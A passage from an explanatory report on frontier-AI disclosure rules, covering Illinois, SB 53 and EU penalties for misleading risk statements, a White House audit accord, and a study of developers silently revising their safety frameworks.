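All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A misleading score on a reasoning test or an exaggerated claim about fair hiring would fall outside this rule, though ordinary consumer law might cover it.

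The invented system card is a harder case. The state could argue that giving the 56% without the 71% misled readers about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The developer could reply that the test measured laboratory troubleshooting, not weapons. It could also invoke Illinois's exemption for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, although good faith is not a defense under the FTC's policy on deception. But it would be hard to call the card reasonable when the developer had agreed in writing that a score like 71% meant it couldn't rule out the skill.

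Even if the state won, the fine for a first violation couldn't exceed $1 million, which a developer earning $20 million a week from a model makes in about eight hours. The bad publicity might well cost the developer more. Only the attorney general can sue, so a customer or investor misled by the card can't seek compensation under this law.

The EU's maximum fine is far higher, at 3% of annual revenue, or €300 million for a company with €10 billion in revenue. However, the AI Act's specific penalty for misleading information covers what a company tells the European Commission in response to a formal request, so a misleading sentence in a press release is not automatically a violation.

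No fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to be public yet. Illinois's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Nobody can yet judge how informative its audit reports will be or how much developers will redact.

### The White House accord

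The accord will probably produce outside audits sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that its six signatories promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes the accord as saying that each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". The auditor reports to the board committee. None of the accord's four layers requires publishing the report or a summary of it.

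President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. But the text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law later.

Stan reports that the deadlines set in December give the companies until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could therefore sign a contract before the company has set the standards its controls should meet. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

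Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's company sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules about who can provide them. The question is still reasonable, because the third layer calls for an independent auditor but includes no test of independence or competence.

### Do developers disclose changes to their own rules?

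Existing disclosure duties have already been tested once, on the safety frameworks that an Illinois auditor will have to check developers against. Developers often revise these frameworks, and SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

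In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined whether readers could use the developers' own explanations to learn what had changed. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Eight of the revisions came with an explanation, and those eight contained 392 material changes in total.

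| What the developer's explanation included | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or its general type | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes combines the last two rows. Developers didn't mention the change at all in 30% of cases.

Some of the changes affected outside testing. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's list of 12 changes did not mention this. Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous research ability had given doubling the pace of progress as an example. The company removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

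The omissions also tended to favor the developers. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In revisions that developers explained, 70% of these changes were silent by the stricter standard, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions. If the direction of a change made no difference, at least seven of eight would lean the same way about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Zhu doesn't infer that the omissions were deliberate.

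The percentages also depend on how Zhu classified the changes. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, classified them first, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases. No other person classified them independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50, the silent share was 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's classification. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one model's judgment, but models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

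The legal duty has shown little sign of helping so far. The silent share was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and some of these developers may not have been subject to it.

Zhu argues that the laws require the wrong disclosure. A developer can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed, so Zhu would require a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would meet most of this requirement. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, and the one that Zhu traced in full showed all five material changes. Anthropic didn't publish one for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent by the stricter standard.

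The state laws are similarly weak on test results. A developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but it doesn't have to list every test it ran, so readers may never learn of some failures. Zhu could find the silent changes because both versions of each framework were public, but outsiders have no second document that would reveal an unreported test.
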